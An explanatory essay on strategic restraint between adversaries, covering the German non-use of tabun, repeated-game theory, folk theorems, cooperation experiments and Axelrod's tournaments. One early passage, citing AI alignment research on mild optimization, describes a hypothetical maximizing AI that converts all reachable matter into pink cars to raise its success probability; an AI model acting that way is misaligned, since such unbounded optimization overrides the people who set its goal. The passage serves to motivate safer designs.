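# Strategic restraint between adversaries: repeated games, nuclear deterrence and limited war

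## What would count as restraint, and when can it pay at all?

Strategic restraint means leaving an available advantage over an adversary unused. Economists and mathematicians study it through game theory, which models choices whose results depend on what others choose. Historians and strategists study it in arms races, nuclear deterrence and wars where both sides hold back some of their weapons.

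Germany, for example, never used the nerve gas tabun against Allied troops or cities in the Second World War, though the Allies had nothing like it. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for new insecticides at I. G. Farben, first made tabun in December 1936, and it turned out to kill people through the lungs and the skin. *History of Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a US Army account, puts German output at about 12,000 tons between 1942 and 1945. According to SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, the Allies had no confirmed intelligence of tabun until they captured the first weapons containing it in April 1945.

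Germany held back partly because of a mistake. von Hippel (2022) describes a meeting in May 1943 at which Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Otto Ambros, the chemist whom the army had ordered to build the factory, replied that the Allies knew of it too and could make more. The Allies did not know of tabun, but they had plenty of older gases and a growing bomber force. Churchill had announced a year earlier that Britain would gas military targets all over Germany if Germany gassed the Soviet army. SIPRI judges that fear of retaliation became Germany's main constraint once Germany had lost control of the air.

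Other factors also discouraged the use of gas. It would have slowed the tank columns of 1940 and 1941 and burdened supply lines, its effect depended on the weather, and Hitler, whom British mustard gas had injured in 1918, disliked it. F. J. Brown, a historian cited by SIPRI, thinks gas went unused more because armies had not adopted it as an ordinary weapon than because they feared retaliation. General Alden Waitt, writing in 1946, gave most of the credit to fear of American retaliation, but he was not a neutral judge because he headed the US Army's chemical service.

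None of these explanations requires Hitler to have had modest aims, and his government was murdering people with gas in its camps. The case raises the questions of whether an agent facing an adversary ever does better by holding back than by pressing every advantage, and what an observer can conclude from such restraint about what the agent wants.

### Action, aim and search

"Restraint" can refer to what an agent does, to what it wants, or to how hard it looks for a way to get it.

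Restraint in action means passing up a gain that is available now, whatever the reason. A landlord who could raise the rent in January but doesn't, because a good tenant might move out, shows restraint in action. An empty flat would cost more than the increase would bring in, so this landlord may still be a maximizer, an agent that picks whatever option it expects to give it the most of what it values.

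Restraint in aim means having a goal with a ceiling, so that gains past some level are worth little or nothing to the agent. For example, a driver who only wants enough petrol to get home has little or no use for a free extra barrel once the tank is full.

Restraint in search means limiting the effort spent looking for a good plan. For example, someone who needs a room for one night might book the first clean one within budget without reading the other four hundred listings.

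A modest aim does not guarantee a modest search for ways to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI risk, gives an example. Suppose a machine's score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the score. But the machine can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car above one with a 0.999 chance. If converting all the matter within reach into pink cars would raise the chance to 0.99999, the machine does that.

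This example and the wider question of whether restraint can survive an adversary both come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers there, alarmed by what a very capable maximizer might do, have looked for designs that stop short of maximizing. One is the satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough by a fixed standard. Another is the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1% of outcomes instead of seeking the single best. The general goal, called mild optimization, is an AI that does a task well enough without searching for the most extreme way to do it. The worry is that other agents may optimize harder, take whatever such an agent leaves, and beat it.

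### When holding back is a gift

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff reflects everything the player cares about, which can include other people's welfare. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a combination of strategies in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the outcome can still be bad for all of them.

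In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. For example, two armies might dispute a strip of land and care about nothing else. Each can press or hold. If only one presses, it takes three kilometres from the other; if both press or both hold, the line stays where it is. Each army does better by pressing whatever the other does, because it gains three kilometres if the other holds and avoids losing three if the other presses. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to press. Mutual restraint would leave the line in the same place, so neither army would be better off with it.

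The same reasoning covers every zero-sum game between two players. Whatever one player gives up, the other receives. Any favor in return would lose the opponent exactly what the giver gained, so an opponent who wants the most it can get will never grant one, and the players cannot bargain. The economist Schelling (1960) concludes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that threats and promises have no role in such games. If a message between the players helps one of them, it must harm the other, who can make it useless by playing a minimax strategy, one whose worst possible result is as good as the player can make it. Such a strategy may require choosing moves at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the safe course is to play each move a third of the time. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value, a payoff that one player can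 guarantee and that the other can stop it from exceeding. Restraint therefore cannot get a player more than this value against a competent opponent.

A chess player who sacrifices a pawn for a stronger attack is still pressing, because the payoff in chess is the result of the game and pawns are only a means to it. A pool hustler who loses the early games on purpose to raise the stakes is doing much the same, and the trick works only against someone who plays badly. The limit to two players matters because in a zero-sum game with three, two players can gain together at the expense of the third, which gives them a reason to go easy on each other.

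### When both sides can lose

The two armies were unusual in that neither minded losing soldiers. Once casualties count in the payoffs, both sides do worse when both press than when both hold, so the game is no longer zero-sum. It is a mixed-motive game, in which some outcomes are better for both players than others.

Schelling, who chose that term, gives the example of Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, out of contact, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, their interests are exactly opposed. If both win when they get off at the same station, whichever it is, they are partners with a communication problem. In the mixed case, both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at another. Only the payoffs differ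 between these cases, so nobody can tell from the moves alone whether two adversaries are in a zero-sum contest.

Schelling thought pure conflict was a rare limiting case even in war, an idea that was new to some experienced people. John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament, admitted that until he read Schelling he had not understood that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum. He had known that enemies may have common interests, but had assumed these were separable from the conflict.

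The restraint over gas fits a war of mixed interests better than a strictly zero-sum one. In a zero-sum war, a general exchange of gas would have helped one side as much as it hurt the other, so whichever side stood to gain would have had a reason to begin. Neither did. This is only suggestive, because SIPRI also found that each side tended to overrate the other's chemical weapons, and two sides that both expect to lose an exchange will avoid it even in a zero-sum war. A better argument is that gassing London would not have reduced the suffering caused by gas in German cities. *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), makes this point about suffering in general, which does not cancel out the way opposing armies can. It follows that a threat to hurt can work only between adversaries whose interests are not absolutely opposed.

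### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A common interest in restraint does not by itself give either side a reason to show any. The standard demonstration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) uses the payoffs below, with player A's listed first.

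| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Axelrod's terms, the payoff of 5 is the temptation to defect, 3 is the reward for mutual cooperation, 1 is the punishment for mutual defection and 0 is the sucker's payoff. Cooperating here is a form of restraint because the player passes up an available gain.

Suppose the players meet once, choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is better in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Explaining this to the players does not help them, because a player convinced that the other will cooperate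 has even more to gain by defecting.

Two conditions define the game and matter more than the exact numbers. The payoffs, from highest to lowest, must be temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoff. The reward must also exceed the average of the temptation and the sucker's payoff, here 3 against 2.5, or the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. Axelrod's political example is a pair of industrial countries with barriers against each other's exports. Both would be better off without the barriers, but each is better off keeping its own whatever the other does. Economists often dispute that last premise, though governments tend to bargain as if it were true.

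In some mixed-motive games, restraint can benefit a player even in a single meeting. When two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and a crash is the worst outcome for both drivers, giving way is the best response to a driver who will not stop. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint always leaves a player worse off than defecting would, so the hope for cooperation depends on the players meeting again.

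Even repeated play is not enough to sustain cooperation if the players know which round is the last. In the last of ten rounds, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so cooperating then cannot bring about cooperation in the tenth, and they defect in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This reasoning fails if the players do not know which round is the last, which Axelrod takes to be the usual situation in life.

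Game theorists measure how much the future counts with the discount factor, written δ. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. If that chance is 0.9 and the player also values a point next round at 0.95 of a point now, the two multiply to give a δ of 0.855. A player who receives 3 points in every round, with no fixed end, has a stream worth

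3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

With δ at 0.5 this comes to 6 points, and with δ at 0.9 it comes to 30. Mutual defection, at 1 point a round, gives 2 and 10. Repeating a zero-sum game creates no such shared gain, because the players' totals still add up to zero as long as both use the same δ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ at 0.9, the rounds after the present one are worth 27 points today if both players cooperate in them and 9 if both defect. Each player therefore has 18 points at stake in the future, against the 2 extra points from defecting on a cooperator today. Those 18 points can restrain a player only if the other's later moves depend on what the player does now.

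## How can the prospect of meeting again make restraint the best choice?

The harshest way to make later moves depend on present ones is to stop cooperating for good. Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until either player defects and then defects for ever. Suppose B plays grim trigger and A, who cares only about A's own points, is deciding whether to defect. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, as before. If A defects now, A gets 5 in this round. B then defects for ever, so A can do no better than defect too and get 1 a round from then on. Cooperating is at least as good when

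3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. With δ at 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. A maximizer who faces grim trigger and gives the next round at least half the weight of this one therefore has no reason to defect.

B's threat is also credible. Once someone has defected, grim trigger has both players defect forever, and neither can gain by cooperating alone. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they remain best responses to each other after every possible history, including histories the players never expect to see. This requirement rules out equilibria that rest on a threat nobody would want to carry out.

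Tit for Tat, which won Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. It punishes more mildly, so A can defect, cooperate in the next round while B retaliates, and then defect again. This gives A 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is at least as good only if 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. At a δ of 0.6, cooperating with Tit for Tat is worth 7.5 points, defecting for ever is worth 6.5, and alternating is worth about 7.8.

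When δ is above 2/3, Tit for Tat has a different weakness. Suppose A defects once by accident. If both players keep copying each other's last move, B defects in the next round, A defects in the round after that, and they continue to alternate. B then receives 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which at this δ is worth less than the 3 a round it would get by letting the accident pass. A patient B would therefore not want to carry out the threat, so a pair of Tit for Tat players is not in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

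### What patient players can sustain

Grim trigger works in many games besides the Prisoner's Dilemma. To say how many, game theorists use the average payoff per round, which is the value of a stream of payoffs multiplied by 1 − δ. A player who gets 3 in every round has an average payoff of 3, whatever δ is.

The feasible payoffs are the averages that the players can reach by mixing the outcomes of the one-round game, either by varying their moves over time or by letting a public coin toss decide. In Axelrod's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, these payoffs fill a four-sided figure with corners at (3, 3), (5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 5).

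A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff the others can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A's best reply is also to defect. No equilibrium can give a player less than this, because a player who correctly expects the others' moves can make the best reply to them in each round (Manea, 2016, *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*). In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the others can hold a player to this value only by choosing their moves at random.

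The economist James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. In his proof, which generalizes grim trigger, the players follow an agreed plan until someone departs from it, and then play the one-round equilibrium forever. Results of this kind are called folk theorems because game theorists passed the first of them around before anyone published it.

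Friedman's threat to return to the one-round equilibrium is weak in games where that equilibrium gives the players good payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) removed this limitation in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. They proved that two sufficiently patient players can sustain, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax value. The theorem extends Friedman's result in games where the players can hurt each other more than they would in a single meeting. It adds nothing for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection already holds both players to their minmax values.

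### Punishments that players will carry out

One of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples has this structure, here with "refrain" and "attack" as names for the two moves.

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, −2 |
| **A attacks** | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |

An attack harms the attacker more than it harms the victim. Each player does better by refraining whatever the other does, so the one-round equilibrium gives both of them 1, and the threat of returning to it deters nobody. However, the minmax value is 0, because a player who refrains under attack gets 0. By the theorem, patient players can therefore sustain an average of, for example, 0.5 each. They could do this by both attacking whenever a public random draw produces an outcome that has a one-in-four chance.

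Nobody would want this arrangement, but it shows the difficulty with punishment clearly. A player who refrains when the plan is to attack gets 0 instead of −1, a gain of 1. Suppose B then has to punish A by attacking while A refrains. B loses 2 points a round and holds A to 0. B will do this only under threat of something worse, and whoever carries out that threat must be threatened with something worse still. Each punishment in the chain has to last longer than the one before. But when players discount the future, distant rounds matter little, so a very long punishment is not much worse than a long one. Fudenberg and Maskin show that the chain cannot be sustained at any δ below 1.

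Their solution is to have both players attack for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the plan. In this example, one round is enough if δ is at least 2/3. A player who cheats gains 1 now but gets −1 in the next round instead of an expected 0.5, a loss worth 1.5δ now. A player who refuses to attack during the punishment also gains 1, but restarts the punishment and so loses another 1.5δ. The same punishment therefore deters both kinds of cheating, without a heavier threat.

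Limited punishment works in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. If both players defect for two rounds after any defection and then resume cooperating, a player who cheats gains 2 and loses 2δ + 2δ². This deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.62, slightly above the 0.5 that grim trigger requires. A single round of punishment is never enough with Axelrod's payoffs, because the loss of 2δ is always less than the gain of 2.

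With three or more players, there may be no set of moves that holds every player to their minmax value at once, so the punishers need another motive. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward them. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minmax value for a fixed number of rounds. After that, each punisher receives a small permanent bonus and the offender does not. A punisher who shirks becomes the next offender and loses the bonus.

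Suppose a player who punishes loses 10 points a round for five rounds, then receives a bonus of 0.1 in every later round. With δ at 0.999, the bonus is worth almost 100 points today, far more than the loss of at most 50. With δ at 0.99, it is worth less than 10, so the players would need a larger bonus or a stronger penalty for shirking. The theorem therefore guarantees only that some δ below 1 is high enough. For a given game and set of payoffs, the necessary δ may be very close to 1.

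The bonus has to reach the punishers without reaching the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore assume full dimensionality, which means that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Each player's payoff can then rise or fall separately. In their example of what can go wrong without this assumption, three players each choose one of two options, and all three get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, but they also get 0, and any later reward for them would reward the third player equally. In this game no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4, however patient the players are, although the minmax value is 0.

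Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, found that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players rank all gambles over the outcomes in the same way. A coalition cannot rely on one member to punish another whose gains and losses exactly match its own. The condition is unnecessary when there are only two adversaries.

### A known last round

The theorems assume that the players never reach a round they know to be the last. If they know in advance which round is the last, the reasoning already given for ten rounds, which game theorists call backward induction, leads them to defect from the start. Defecting in every round is then the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the game lasts a thousand rounds.

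Benoît and Krishna (1998) argue in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that cooperation fails before a known ending less because of the number of rounds than because the players have nothing left to threaten at the end. If the one-round game has two equilibria, one better for both players than the other, the players can save the better one for the last rounds as a reward for good behavior, so cooperation can survive a known ending. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so it offers no such reward. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a small chance that the opponent is irrational in the right way can also supply the missing threat, although different assumptions about the irrationality lead to very different outcomes.

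Cooperation can fail in an endless game for the same reason, if the players know that future cooperation will eventually be worth less than the gain from defecting. Benoît and Krishna describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives 0, while δ falls gradually from nearly 1 towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. If the temptation payoff is 5, cooperation under grim trigger needs a δ of at least 3/5. The players know that δ will eventually drop below this level, so cooperation must end then, and because they expect this, they won't cooperate in earlier rounds either. If the temptation payoff is 4, δ only needs to be at least 1/2, which it always is, so cooperation is possible.

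People learn to defect gradually, from the last round backwards, and so cooperate for longer than backward induction implies. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one, in which participants played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner and a known length of four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with the payoffs more favorable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90% with practice. Last-round cooperation dwindled, and the round in which cooperation most often broke down moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Simulations based on how each participant learned still showed some cooperation in the early rounds after 1,000 games.

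Germany never used tabun in the war, even on the point of defeat, when its government had little future left to protect. It may still have feared retaliation within days, or the practical objections to gas may have mattered more. A government that expects to fall soon loses one reason for restraint but may still have others.

### Opponents who will not be there to punish

The threat of punishment in later rounds cannot deter a player who will not play them. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study one long-lived player who meets a succession of opponents, each for a single round. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players move at the same time, every short-lived opponent defects. However high the long-lived player's δ is, that player gains nothing by cooperating and defects too.

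The order of moves can restore cooperation. If the short-lived player moves first, the long-lived player can answer a defection within the same round. The short-lived player then has a reason to cooperate, and so does the long-lived player, because future short-lived players will have heard about any betrayal. If the short-lived player moves second, cooperation fails again. For example, a shop that depends on its reputation can deal honestly with tourists who pay in advance, but it would be unwise to let them pay after they get home. Cooperation also depends on each short-lived player knowing how the long-lived player has behaved before.

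### Moves that players misread

So far, each player has seen exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that two grim trigger players each mistake the other's cooperation for defection in 1% of rounds. On average, one of them will make this mistake after about 50 rounds, and cooperation then ends permanently. Two Tit for Tat players take turns retaliating after a single mistake, which lowers their average payoff per round from 3 to 2.5 until another mistake changes the pattern.

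Shorter punishments do less damage, which is a reason to prefer two rounds of defection to an endless feud. They work well when a player defects by accident and both players see it. If only one player believes a defection took place, the two may disagree about when the punishment began and when it should end. That player's punishment then looks to the other like a new offense.

More patience does not always cure this problem. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss business partnerships and cartels in which each member sees the result but not what the others did. A bad month might mean that somebody cheated or that customers stayed away. To deter cheating, the members have to punish some bad months, and they will sometimes punish bad luck. Patient players can still come close to full cooperation if they can tell from the evidence, at least statistically, who is likely to have cheated. They can then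 transfer gains from the suspect to the others instead of making everyone suffer. When the evidence fits every suspect equally well, they may have to punish everyone, and some of the value of cooperation is lost.

### Permission without prediction

Even with a long future and clear information, the folk theorems do not guarantee cooperation. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at every δ, because a player who expects the other to always defect can do no better than defect.

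Regular exploitation can be an equilibrium too. Suppose a public coin is tossed before each round. On heads both players cooperate, and on tails A defects while B cooperates. A then averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and B averages (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5. If either player departs from the plan, both defect for ever.

B is most tempted to defect on heads, when doing so would bring 5 points instead of 3. B would gain 2 points at once but lose an average of 0.5 in every later round, so B complies as long as 0.5δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2. This requires a δ of at least 0.8, whereas A needs only 0.4. The patience that makes mutual restraint possible also leads B to accept exploitation, because complying brings an average of 1.5 points a round, compared with the 1 point a round that would follow defection.

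B cooperates on every toss because that is the better of its two poor options, though an onlooker might attribute it to modest aims or unusual kindness. A exploits this half the time and does very well. For a single pair of equally strong players, the theorem does not favor (3, 3) over (4, 1.5). It shows that restraint can be a best response to the right expectations, but it does not explain where those expectations come from.

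### What people do when the players are equal

Laboratory experiments can show which equilibrium, if any, people reach. After each round, a computer continues the game with a fixed probability, which serves as δ. Participants know this probability but not when the game will end. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 such studies, including some of one-round games. The data cover 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Both players in a pair always faced the same payoffs. Dal Bó, Fréchette or both co-wrote the studies that supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

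Practice strongly affects how often people cooperate. The table gives statistical estimates of how often they cooperate in the first round of a game, for payoffs equivalent to 4, 3, 1 and 0. A "game" here is a whole series of rounds with one partner.

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh game** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth game** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

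Experienced players respond strongly to δ, in the direction the theory predicts, but beginners hardly respond to it. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, in which people played only one game under each set of conditions, found such weak effects.

Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds and the same expected length. People cooperated more when the ending was random, as they should if the threat of later punishment is what holds them back.

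A cooperative equilibrium makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. By their seventh game, people cooperated in 14% of first rounds when δ was too low for such an equilibrium and in 49% when it was high enough. By the fifteenth game, the rates were 17% and 53%. Roughly half of the experienced players still began by defecting when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and would have earned both players more.

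Dal Bó and Fréchette explain this by uncertainty about the other player. The condition for grim trigger assumes that the opponent is playing grim trigger too. A real participant has to guess, and cooperating with someone who always defects gives a lower first-round payoff than defecting. Suppose A thinks that B will play either grim trigger or permanent defection, and has to choose between the same two strategies. With Axelrod's payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 A needs to be certain that B is playing it. At a δ of 0.6, a 50% chance is enough to make cooperating worthwhile. The required chance falls to 20% at a δ of 0.75 and to about 6% at 0.9.

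The same calculation explains why cooperation was common in one experiment and very rare in another, although it was an equilibrium in both. In the first, δ was 0.875, and both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated were small. A player needed only about a 5% chance of meeting a cooperator to make cooperating worthwhile. In the second, δ was 0.75, and the loss from being cheated was eight times the gain per round from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so a player needed an 80% chance. The condition for grim trigger does not include the loss from being cheated, because nobody is cheated in the equilibrium it describes, but people who are unsure of each other take that loss into account.

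When cooperating was the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect, 63% of first-round choices in the fifteenth game were cooperative. High rates appeared only when conditions were well beyond this 50% standard, so meeting it is not enough to predict high cooperation. People were also about 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, although they were usually facing somebody new. Luck in early partners could therefore lead one group towards trust and another towards defection, even with the same payoffs and the same δ.

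Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, ran experiments with 240 people in Düsseldorf and Potsdam at δ of 0.9 and 0.95, with larger rewards for mutual cooperation than earlier studies had used at those values. Combined with older data, their results show that cooperation rises with both δ and the reward, reaching about 90% of all choices. At the highest reward, however, it fell slightly when δ went from 0.9 to 0.95.

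The older data in their comparison also show that cooperation can remain rare even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. At a δ of 0.5, people cooperated in about 8% of choices when the reward was too small for such an equilibrium, and in only 21% when a larger reward made one possible. With the larger reward, a player would have needed to be about 72% sure of meeting a cooperator for cooperation to be the better choice.

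Most of this cooperation seems to be calculated, with many players limiting what they do rather than what they want. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that people who give away more money in a separate generosity test do not cooperate more when cooperation is an equilibrium, although they do when it is not. In one experiment, participants could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They cooperated less in the last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation when no more rounds would follow.

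In repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, three strategies (permanent defection, grim trigger and Tit for Tat) accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which researchers had estimated players' strategies or asked for them. Unconditional cooperation was rare. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) dispute the details in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They reanalyzed 12 experiments and concluded that people choose partly at random in each round and fall into defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. The two cooperating types differ mainly in how readily they cooperate in the first round.

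## Why did restrained programs win Axelrod's tournaments, and would they win now?

The folk theorems describe players who correctly expect each other's strategies. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, wanted to know how to play well without knowing what the opponent will do. In 1979 he invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to write computer programs to play it, and he received 14 entries. Each program played 200 rounds against each of the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. The program with the highest average score over all its matches won.

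*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the scores. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points. The next seven programs averaged between 472 and 500. All eight were "nice", Axelrod's word for programs that never defect first, although for this tournament he disregarded defections in the last few rounds. The best of the other programs averaged 401.

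Axelrod then published a detailed analysis of these results and held a second tournament, with 63 programs. Entrants no longer knew how long the matches would be, so they could not plan to defect in the last round. Anatol Rapoport, the game theorist who had submitted Tit for Tat to the first tournament, entered it again, and it won again.

Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, and this restraint keeps it from starting needless feuds. It retaliates at once, which discourages an opponent from continuing to exploit that restraint. It forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again. It is also clear, so an opponent can work out that cooperating with it pays. Axelrod also advised players not to envy an opponent's higher score and not to be too clever.

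### Winning a tournament without winning a match

Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. This short record, with C for cooperation and D for defection, shows why.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's move** | C | D | D | C | C | D | |
| **Tit for Tat's move** | C | C | D | D | C | C | |
| **Opponent's points** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
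| **Tit for Tat's points** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 12 |

Tit for Tat falls five points behind in round 2, when the opponent starts to defect. It recovers those points in round 4, when the opponent cooperates again while Tit for Tat is still retaliating. It cannot get ahead, because each of its defections follows one by the opponent. A match therefore ends either level or with Tit for Tat five points behind. In the first tournament, it tied with seven of the other 14 programs and lost to the other seven.

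These small losses matter little if other matches go well. Suppose two entries play Tit for Tat and a third always defects, with 200 rounds to a match. The defector beats each Tit for Tat program by 204 points to 199, and earns 200 against its own copy. Each Tit for Tat program earns 600 against the other and 600 against its own copy. The defector therefore finishes last, averaging 203 points to their 466, despite beating them both. Similarly, in the first tournament, the program that won the most matches, 12, averaged 328 points and came 11th.

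Tit for Tat needs few cooperative partners when matches are long. In a large field of only Tit for Tat and permanent defectors, Tit for Tat earns more than the defectors if at least about one program in 400 plays it. If matches last five rounds, more than one in seven must play it, because there is less time to make up for being cheated at the start.

### How much depended on the design

Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol, who submitted Tit for Tat), Seale and Colman think that Axelrod's conclusions depend too much on his choice of tournament. They point out that football leagues rank teams mainly by results, not by goals scored. If Axelrod had ranked programs by match wins, Tit for Tat would have come last. In his first tournament, a program's rank by wins had almost no relation to its rank by points. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, those that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

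If programs are ranked by wins instead of points, however, each match is zero-sum because only the lead matters, so restraint cannot help and a program that always defects never loses. Counting wins is therefore appropriate if the tournament is meant to represent governments that only want to be ahead of their rivals, but points are the better measure if the governments want trade for its own sake.

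Rapoport and colleagues also tested a format that split the 15 programs, including the random one, into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. They tried every possible grouping. Tit for Tat reached the final most often, in 42% of the tournaments, but won only 11% of them. Two other nice programs won 30% and 25%.

Those two appear to have done so well by defecting in the last two rounds. Each earned 600 points against Tit for Tat and left it with 595, exactly the scores that 198 rounds of cooperation followed by two defections would produce. Most finalists were nice programs that would otherwise have tied at 600, so a late defection could decide the final. Axelrod had closed off this opportunity in his second tournament. The success of nice programs in general held up much better than that of Tit for Tat, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of these two-stage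 tournaments.

In Axelrod's own ranking, the order of the eight nice programs depended largely on how they scored against two programs that were not nice, which he called kingmakers. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against each of them, while the sixth-place program earned 319 against one and 200 against the other. A different nice program might have won if other opponents had replaced these two.

The winner also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point, while a lone defector gained 200 and the victim lost 200, one betrayal would wipe out the victim's gains from 200 rounds of cooperation. Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that Tit for Tat might not win such a tournament, and they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

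### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for the first tournament is lost, but the 63 programs from the second survive in Fortran, an old programming language. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running on modern computers. Axelrod had played only five matches between each pair, averaging 151 rounds each. Some programs make random choices, so luck could decide the order of programs with similar scores. Knight and colleagues ran the whole tournament 25,000 times.

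Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, originally third, won about 31%, and seven others shared the rest. Tit for Tat averaged 2.88 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.86, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner. The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues had corrected a bug in its code, and nobody knows whether the bug affected the original result.

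Borufsen's program usually plays like Tit for Tat, but it has ways to break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and starts defecting if the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time. These precautions helped little against the original field, where programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Many entrants had read about Tit for Tat's first victory and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated with it.

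Tit for Tat usually still won when newer strategies joined this field. Knight and colleagues took 209 newer strategies from a public software library and added one, two, three or four at a time, in every possible combination. Tit for Tat won between 61% and 85% of these tournaments, depending on how many strategies were added. The newcomers were always a small minority, though, so most of its opponents were still the ones it had faced when it won before.

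### Noise and forgiveness

Tit for Tat does worse with noise, a small chance that a player makes the opposite move from the one intended. When two Tit for Tat programs play each other, a slip can set off alternating retaliation, and further slips can lead to mutual defection or restore cooperation. In a very long match, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the slips are, so they average 2.25 points a round instead of the 3 they would get without noise.

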